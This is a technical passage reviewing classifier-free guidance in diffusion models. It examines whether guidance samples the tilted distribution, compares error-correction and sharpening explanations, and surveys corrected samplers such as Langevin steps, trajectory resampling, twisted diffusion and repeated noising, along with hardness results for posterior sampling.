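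In the five highlighted prompts, the predicted mode's share grew with $\gamma$, but the other mode still appeared even at $\gamma=12$. These prompts had the largest increases among those where the predicted mode's share began below 60%, so they show how strong the effect can be rather than its typical strength.

The prediction is also less independent of the outcome than it seems, because the altered noise went through the same sampler at $\gamma=12$. In one dimension the two would always agree, because deterministic trajectories can't cross. Zero noise is the median of the starting noises, so it would end in whichever of two modes gets most of the samples. This isn't guaranteed for images, but a central starting point will often end up where most of the others do.

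A photograph of a fox facing left fits the prompt "a fox" as well as its mirror image does. Both have the same likelihood, so an exact tilt would leave the split between left and right at its value for $\gamma=1$. If guidance changes the split, the output can't be the tilted distribution for a likelihood that treats the two sides alike. A trained network might not treat them alike, in which case network error would contribute to the change. Even so, comparing two equally likely options comes closer to a direct test of the target than any overall metric does, because one property of the target is known in advance.

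### Correcting errors or sharpening

The improvement in FID above $\gamma=1$ is strong evidence that guidance makes up for errors in the model. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that the error that makes guidance useful is in the unconditional model. They compared unconditional ImageNet samples that a classifier assigned to a given class with conditional samples for that class. The conditional samples formed more distinct groups in a two-dimensional map of the samples' features. With exact networks and a good classifier, the two sets should look much the same.

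A cruder second model can help because of the way guidance combines the two. Suppose that both models estimate the same score $s$, that the better one has error $e$, and that the weaker one makes the same mistakes $k$ times as strongly. The guided score is then

$$\gamma(s+e)+(1-\gamma)(s+ke)=s+\big(1-(\gamma-1)(k-1)\big)\,e .$$

The error vanishes at $\gamma=k/(k-1)$. If the weaker model's errors are twice as large, that happens at $\gamma=2$, and by $\gamma=3$ the error is back to its original size with the opposite sign. The errors of real networks won't be exactly proportional, but the calculation shows why moderate guidance could help and stronger guidance could do harm, even without any tilt.

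Karras and colleagues proposed autoguidance in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024). As Pfrommer and colleagues describe it, the method replaces the unconditional model with a lower-capacity conditional one. Both models then have the same condition, so if both were exact, their scores would cancel and guidance would do nothing at any strength. Any benefit has to come from the difference in their errors.

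Classifier-free guidance mixes the effect of tilting with the effect of contrast with a poor model, because the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores contains both the true gradient of the likelihood and the difference between their errors. If the images improve because of tilting, a more accurate unconditional model should help, but if they improve because of the contrast, it should make guidance less useful, a possibility that Pfrommer and colleagues raise themselves.

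An early experiment by Ho and Salimans gives weak evidence on this. When they raised the share of unconditional training in their 64-pixel model from 10% to 50%, guidance of the same strength had less effect. At $\gamma=5$, the Inception Score fell from 260 to 225 and the FID from 26.2 to 21.5. A smaller difference between the conditional and unconditional scores would explain this. But the conditional model also received less training, and its unguided FID worsened from 1.80 to 2.21, so the experiment did not vary the unconditional model alone.

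Correction can't be the whole explanation, because guidance also reduces variety. Dhariwal and Nichol tested a two-stage version of their 256-pixel model, which generates a small image and then enlarges it with a second diffusion model. Using two stages raised precision from 0.69 to 0.72 and left recall at 0.63. Guidance at $\gamma=2$ raised precision to 0.82 but lowered recall to 0.52. Even the weakest guidance in the comparison of classifiers, $s=0.25$, reduced recall from 0.65 to 0.62. The inflated recall of poor models may account for part of the drop at low strengths, but is unlikely to explain a recall of 0.32 at $\gamma=11$.

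Sharpening alone isn't enough either. Dhariwal and Nichol's low-temperature samples were blurred and had low precision as well as low recall. The direction of the push seems to be what matters, and in guidance that direction depends on how the image relates to the condition.

Several groups have tried to keep the benefits of guidance and reduce its drawbacks by applying it mainly at middle noise levels. Ventura and colleagues note that the theories of Pavasovic and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues both led to this recommendation, and that in experiments it kept the classes distinct while limiting the loss of variety. These results do not show why guidance works, because restricting it to some noise levels reduces both the accumulated path penalty and the accumulated network error.

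On balance, the tables suggest that much of the benefit of weak guidance comes from correcting errors, and that increasing the strength beyond the best FID mostly makes images more recognisable but less varied. In Ho and Salimans' 128-pixel model, the FID at $\gamma=2$ was already worse than without guidance. Much higher strengths produce images that look less like a random draw from the dataset. People may have good reasons to prefer such images, but FID can't be used to assess those reasons.

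The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because an accurate tilt can correct a flawed model. If the model produces bad images that a good classifier does not recognise as the requested class, reweighting by the likelihood makes those images rarer. Dhariwal and Nichol cite an example from Razavi and colleagues, who improved the FID of another type of generative model by using a classifier to reject poor samples.

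The same idea would allow a fairer test of guidance than any of these tables. The test would draw unguided samples from the conditional model and accept each with probability $p(c|x)^{\gamma-1}$, using the classifier's estimate for clean images. The accepted samples would follow the model's own distribution with exactly the tilt that guidance is meant to produce. Comparing them with guided samples from the same networks would show how much of the gain in quality and loss of variety an exact tilt would have produced. The extra computation is moderate if the classifier is confident about most unguided samples. If half of them have a probability of 0.9 and half of 0.1, the test keeps 41% of the samples at $\gamma=3$ and 30% at $\gamma=6$.

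## Samplers built to reach the tilted distribution: what they cost and what they reveal

If guidance misses the tilted distribution for the reasons given so far, a sampler with the missing correction should produce visibly different samples. They should be more spread out in Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example and cover the whole class when two classes never overlap. Researchers have tried adding steps at each noise level, weighting many trajectories, repeatedly noising and denoising a finished sample, and learning the correct guidance in advance.

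### Extra Langevin steps at each noise level

Du and colleagues' 2023 remedy keeps the guided score but adds several Langevin steps after each move to a lower noise level. With exact scores and enough sufficiently small steps, the samples reach the noised-then-tilted density at every level, and at the last level this density is the tilted distribution. Only the last level has to converge for the output to be correct. The earlier levels help because high noise removes the gap between separate modes, which Langevin steps would otherwise rarely cross.

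Even a target with one mode requires many steps. In the Gaussian example at $\gamma=3$, suppose the samples reach the last level with the deterministic sampler's variance of 0.25, but the target variance is 0.5. With a step size of 0.05, each Langevin step closes about 10% of the remaining gap, so closing 98% of it takes about 38 steps. The variance then settles at 0.513 instead of 0.5 because the step size is finite.

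An accept-reject test can remove this last error by rejecting some of the proposed moves. The test requires density ratios, but an ordinary score network outputs only gradients. One can instead train the network to output an energy whose gradient gives the score, but Skreta and colleagues point out that this training requires more compute and may limit what the model can represent.

In Du and colleagues' two-dimensional test, Langevin steps greatly increased the samples' average log-likelihood. That alone doesn't show that the samples followed the right distribution, because placing every sample at the highest peak would give the highest average. The evidence for images is weaker still. Bradley and Nakkiran's extra steps on Stable Diffusion XL often improved quality, but the steps targeted the power $2\gamma-1$, so the resulting images don't show what the tilted distribution at $\gamma$ looks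 like.

### Weighting and resampling trajectories

Skreta and colleagues leave the guided steps unchanged and use the path weight to resample among $K$ trajectories run in parallel. In each step, a trajectory's log-weight grows by $\tfrac12\beta_t\gamma(\gamma-1)\|D_t\|^2|dt|$. The sampler then copies trajectories with large weights and drops those with small weights. With exact scores and small steps, the samples' distribution approaches the tilted distribution as $K$ grows.

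Here is one such step for three trajectories, with $\gamma=3$ and $\beta_t|dt|=0.1$.

| Trajectory | Squared score difference | Growth in log-weight | Weight | Share | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 18% | 0.53 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 24% | 0.71 |
| C | 4 | 1.2 | 3.32 | 59% | 1.76 |

Systematic resampling, which Skreta and colleagues mostly use, lays the shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1. It picks a random starting point below 1/3 and selects the trajectories at that point and at 1/3 and 2/3 beyond it. A starting point of 0.1 selects A once and C twice, and drops B. The procedure then resets the weights to be equal, and fresh noise separates the two copies of C.

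Uneven weights reduce the number of trajectories that effectively contribute. This number is usually measured by the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is 2.3 for these three. In the Gaussian example at $\gamma=3$, reweighting finished samples from the stochastic sampler makes the effective sample size at least 4% smaller than the number of trajectories. This loss is small, but the weights of independent dimensions multiply. With 100 independent copies of the example, the effective sample size is at most 1.2% of the number of trajectories. With 1000 copies, each effective sample requires at least $10^{19}$ trajectories.

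Resampling during the run keeps the weights more even, but the surviving samples then come from only a few of the initial ones. On Stable Diffusion XL, Skreta and colleagues got nearly identical images within each batch, even when the batches were large, and attributed this to the high variance of the weights. They tried two workarounds. The first kept one image from each batch of 64 and started again for the next. The second divided the log-weights by a constant and resampled only during part of the run, which yielded about 16 distinct images from 1024 trajectories, again about one per 64.

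The comparison used eight prompts, each describing two objects in different colours, with 16 images per prompt. CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, ImageReward predicts human preference, and GenEval checks whether the described objects and colours are present.

| Sampler | γ | CLIP score | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 7.5 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
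| Full weights | 5.5 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Reduced weights | 5.5 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The weighted samplers' higher scores are poor evidence that the tilted distribution looks better. Part of the gain could come from using a guidance strength of 5.5 instead of 7.5. Ordinary guidance also ran one trajectory per image, though it could have used the same computation to make 64 images and keep the best. The reduced weights did best on all three measures, even though reducing them gives up the guarantee of reaching the target.

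A test with a known answer gives a better measure of how close the samples are to the target. Skreta and colleagues sampled a sharpened version of a two-dimensional mixture of 40 Gaussians, using exact scores. Resampling reduced the total variation distance to the target from 0.49 to 0.37. A measure based on the samples' energies got slightly worse, from 0.94 to 1.10, though it varied a lot between runs. Resampling therefore helped but left a considerable error, even with 10,000 samples and 1000 steps. The target was a power of a single density, so the test supports the weighting method in general but not its use for guidance in particular.

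Variety also fell when Skreta and colleagues looked for molecules that bind to two proteins at once. For one pair of proteins, resampling throughout the run raised the product of the two predicted binding scores from 75.6 to 91.8 but lowered the share of valid and unique molecules from 99% to 48%. Resampling for only part of the run gave a product of 88.0 and a share of 89%.

### Weights for an approximated likelihood

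Weights can also correct the error of evaluating the likelihood at the denoised estimate, as diffusion posterior sampling does. This is the purpose of the Twisted Diffusion Sampler of Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*. Write $\hat L_t(x_t)$ for the approximate likelihood, $p(x_s|x_t)$ for the unguided step to the next lower noise level $s$, and $q(x_s|x_t)$ for the guided step. Each trajectory starts with weight $\hat L_T(x_T)$, and each step multiplies the weight by

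$$\frac{p(x_s|x_t)}{q(x_s|x_t)}\cdot\frac{\hat L_s(x_s)}{\hat L_t(x_t)}.$$

The first fraction cancels the effect of guidance on the probability of the trajectory. The approximate likelihoods cancel between successive steps, except for the last one, which is exact because the denoised estimate at zero noise is the sample itself. A poor approximation therefore wastes trajectories but doesn't change the limit for large $K$.

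Under regularity conditions, the limit is the exact conditional distribution of the trained diffusion model, including its errors. Using $\hat L_t^\gamma$ throughout, including in the last weight, would make the limit the tilted distribution. The approximation must be positive wherever the true likelihood is positive. In the earlier example, a noisy value of 0 came from $-1$ or $+1$, and the condition was a size of 1. The approximation is zero at that noisy value, so the sampler would discard a trajectory that is certain to satisfy the condition.

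Wu and colleagues tested the sampler on a two-dimensional Gaussian with exact scores and three kinds of condition. The squared error of the estimated conditional mean fell in proportion to $1/K$. Guidance without weights had a significant error that more samples did not reduce. Of these experiments, this one most clearly confirms that removing a predicted bias has the predicted effect, though the error without weights came from approximating the likelihood, and the test checked only the mean.

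On handwritten digits, 64 trajectories gave almost perfect accuracy, while most unweighted samples for the digit 7 did not resemble a 7. The same classifier guided and scored the samples, so the accuracy figure favours methods that follow it closely. Weighting without resampling did about as well as the full method, so the weights seem to account for most of the gain on this easy dataset.

The computation required grows in proportion to $K$, on top of that needed to differentiate through the network. In protein design, Wu and colleagues used eight trajectories to build structures around a given fragment. Their sampler had a higher success rate than RFdiffusion, a model trained for the task, on 11 of 24 problems and a lower rate on another 11. They ran it with the logarithm of the approximate likelihood doubled. Stronger scaling had raised the success rate in a test on one problem, though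 it did not do so on every problem. So the samples closest to the plain conditional distribution were not always the most useful.

### Noising and denoising a finished sample

Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, start from the term that guidance leaves out:

$$\text{correct score}=\text{guided score}+(\gamma-1)\,\nabla R_\gamma(x_t).$$

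Here $R_\gamma$ is a Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It compares the clean samples that could lie behind $x_t$ with and without knowledge of the condition:

$$R_\gamma(x_t)=\frac1{\gamma-1}\ln\int p(x_0|x_t,c)^\gamma\,p(x_0|x_t)^{1-\gamma}\,dx_0 .$$

Bayes' rule gives $p(x_0|x_t,c)/p(x_0|x_t)=L/\mathbb E[L|x_t]$, so $(\gamma-1)R_\gamma$ is the logarithm of the Jensen ratio $\mathbb E[L^\gamma|x_t]/(\mathbb E[L|x_t])^\gamma$. The missing force pushes samples towards places where the condition would change one's expectations most. In the example of two pictures at $\gamma=3$, that change is largest where the better picture has a chance of about 6%. Moufad and colleagues call the force repulsive because it keeps samples from crowding together.

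They also proved that the gradient of $R_\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to the noise variance as the noise vanishes. In the Gaussian example at $\gamma=3$, the guided pull is 25% too strong at a noise variance of 1 but only 0.7% too strong at 0.01. They therefore use guidance only at lower noise:

1. Generate a complete sample with no guidance, or mild guidance.
2. Add noise with a chosen standard deviation $\sigma_*$.
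3. Remove the noise with the deterministic sampler, guided at strength $\gamma$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

If step 3 used the correct score, each round would leave the tilted distribution unchanged, because the sampler would exactly reverse the added noise. Under suitable conditions, the samples would converge to that distribution from any starting point. With the guided score, the method is exact only as $\sigma_*$ goes to zero and the number of rounds goes to infinity. Moufad and colleagues solved a Gaussian case to measure this trade-off. The same calculation for Bradley and Nakkiran's example at $\gamma=3$, starting from unguided samples with variance 1, gives the following values, compared with a target variance of 0.5.

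| Noise variance σ*² | Variance after 2 rounds | Variance in the limit | Rounds to come 99% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.498 | 232 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.483 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.391 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.310 | 2 |

With very little noise, the sampler converges to nearly the right distribution but takes hundreds of rounds, while with a lot of noise it converges quickly to a distribution that is too narrow.

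On 512-pixel ImageNet, Moufad and colleagues compared their sampler with ordinary guidance and with guidance applied only at middle noise levels. Each method used 32 sampling steps in total, so the new sampler needed no extra computation. The DINOv2 distance is computed like FID, but with features from a different network.

| Model | Guidance | FID | DINOv2 distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
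| EDM2-S | constant | 2.30 | 88.7 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| EDM2-S | middle levels only | 1.71 | 80.8 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| EDM2-S | repeated noising | 1.78 | 75.4 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| EDM2-XXL | constant | 1.81 | 56.8 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| EDM2-XXL | middle levels only | 1.50 | 40.1 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| EDM2-XXL | repeated noising | 1.48 | 42.9 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Repeated noising clearly beats constant guidance in both variety and quality. But guidance applied only at middle noise levels does about as well, though it isn't designed to reach the tilted distribution. Both methods avoid guidance at high noise, which could explain most of the improvement.

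The best settings are also far from the limit in which the theory applies. The tuned sampler used only two rounds, and more rounds made the images worse because the fixed budget then left fewer steps for each round. In a text-to-audio test, the amount of guidance in the initial sample still affected the scores after one round. Mild initial guidance gave a Fréchet Audio Distance (the audio version of FID) of 1.61, compared with 1.71 for none and 1.78 for ordinary guidance throughout. A converged chain's output would not depend on its starting point, so these samples did not come from the chain's limiting distribution.

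None of these image and audio experiments measured how close the samples were to the tilted distribution. They show that some corrected samplers get better evaluation scores than ordinary guidance, but not that getting closer to the target causes the improvement.

### Learning the correct guidance

One can also train a network to estimate $\mathbb E[L^\gamma|x_t]$ at every noise level, since the gradient of its logarithm is the correct guidance term. The network is trained to predict $L^\gamma$ from a noised copy of a clean image, where $L$ is the clean image's likelihood under a classifier. Under a squared-error loss, the best prediction is exactly $\mathbb E[L^\gamma|x_t]$, for the same reason that a noise predictor learns the average noise.

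Contrastive energy prediction, which Cheng Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains by comparison instead. It noises several clean samples to the same level, and a network $f$ assigns a number to each. The loss is

$$-\sum_i L_i^\gamma\,\log\frac{e^{f(x_t^i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x_t^j)}} .$$

Its average is lowest when $e^{f(x_t)}$ is proportional to $\mathbb E[L^\gamma|x_t]$. The unknown constant disappears from the gradient, so the guidance is exact if the network reaches this minimum and the score is exact. Sampling then takes about as much computation as classifier guidance and doesn't need many trajectories or repeated rounds.

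The extra work moves to training. A network trained for one value of $\gamma$ is wrong for another unless it takes $\gamma$ as an input. Large values of $L^\gamma$ may also be rare. If a class makes up a thousandth of the data and overlaps with no other, 999 of every 1000 training images have a likelihood of zero. Starting from a conditional model avoids this problem, because the network then only has to learn the average of $L^{\gamma-1}$ over images of the class.

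Both losses fit values, but the sampler uses gradients, so fine ripples like those Sahu and colleagues added to a classifier could also make this guidance inaccurate. In principle, learning removes the error caused by the power, but it can introduce network error instead.

### A limit on fast posterior sampling

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta et al., 2024) proves that no method for sampling conditioned on measurements is fast in every case. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Xun, Gupta and Price, 2025) explains this result with a simplified example. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert on most inputs. This is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography.

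Let $f$ be a one-way permutation of the strings of $d/2$ bits. The data are pairs $(s,f(s))$ for random strings $s$, with a little Gaussian noise added to each of the $d$ numbers. Unconditional samples are easy to make by drawing $s$ and computing $f(s)$. Suppose the measurement contains only the second half, with enough precision to read off $f(s)$. A sample from $p(x|c)$ must have the matching $s$ as its first half, so producing one requires inverting $f$.

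In the full result, a diffusion model can learn the unconditional scores accurately and sample efficiently, but any algorithm that samples the conditional distribution in less than exponential time fails on most measurements. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler's guarantee doesn't exempt it from this limit, because the guarantee gives no bound on how many trajectories are enough.

The result concerns $\gamma=1$ and worst-case data, so it doesn't show that photographs are this hard or explain why guidance misses the tilted distribution for ordinary classes. For such classes, accepting conditional samples with probability $L^{\gamma-1}$ still produces the tilted distribution. The acceptance rate is $\mathbb E[L^\gamma]/p(c)$, which is at least $p(c)^{\gamma-1}$ for $\gamma\ge1$ by Jensen's inequality. With exact networks, ten equally common classes and $\gamma=3$, this takes at most 100 attempts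 per sample on average, in any dimension. For detailed prompts, $p(c)$ is tiny and the bound is too small to be useful, although the actual rate may be much higher.

### Guarantees from Langevin methods

Xun and colleagues avoid the hard part of posterior sampling, which is the likelihood at intermediate noise levels. They consider linear measurements $y=Ax+\xi$, where $A$ is a known matrix and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\eta$. For clean samples, the conditional score is simply

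$$\nabla\log p(x)+\frac{A^{\top}(y-Ax)}{\eta^2}.$$

The algorithm first draws an unconditional sample with the diffusion model. It then adds artificial noise to the measurement, so that the condition is weak at first, and takes Langevin steps for the resulting distribution. It repeats these steps with slightly less noise each time until it reaches the real measurement. Reducing the noise gradually keeps the samples in regions where the learned score is reliable.

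Xun and colleagues proved that the algorithm reaches any required accuracy in polynomial time under strict conditions. The logarithm of the data density must curve downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, which rules out separate modes. The score must also be smooth, and the average fourth power of the error in its estimate must be small. Ordinary diffusion sampling needs only a small average squared error, while plain Langevin sampling needs large errors to be exponentially rare.

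Photographs don't satisfy the curvature condition, so Xun and colleagues also proved a local version. It requires a rough estimate of the true sample, and the density needs to be nearly free of separate peaks only in a region around that sample. The algorithm then samples from the distribution given both the measurement and the estimate. In the example with the one-way function, an estimate within a distance of 1/3 identifies the right string and leaves a Gaussian that is easy to sample, so the difficulty is in finding the right region.

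These guarantees also cover the tilted distribution for this type of measurement. Raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power $\gamma$ is the same as dividing its noise variance by $\gamma$, so the target is the ordinary conditional distribution for a more precise measurement. An exact posterior sampler could reach it by replacing $\eta$ with $\eta/\sqrt\gamma$.

Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion*, keep the usual path through the noise levels and estimate the conditional score at each one. In the notation used here, that score is

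$$\nabla\log p_t(x|c)=\frac{a_t\,\mathbb E[x_0|x_t=x,c]-x}{b_t^2}.$$

The method estimates the expectation by running Langevin steps over the clean samples that could have produced $x_t$ and averaging the results, whereas diffusion posterior sampling uses a single point. Another Langevin procedure supplies the starting samples. The method works with any differentiable likelihood, but it needs an inner sampling run at every noise level.

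Chang and colleagues bound the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the samples would have to move to match the target. The bound holds even when the conditional distribution has several modes. It depends on the accuracy of the learned score and on a condition number that measures how badly the measurement and the data distribution can conflict. If one-way functions exist, no such bound can give fast sampling in every case, so for the hardest measurements either the bound's conditions fail or the required computation becomes enormous.
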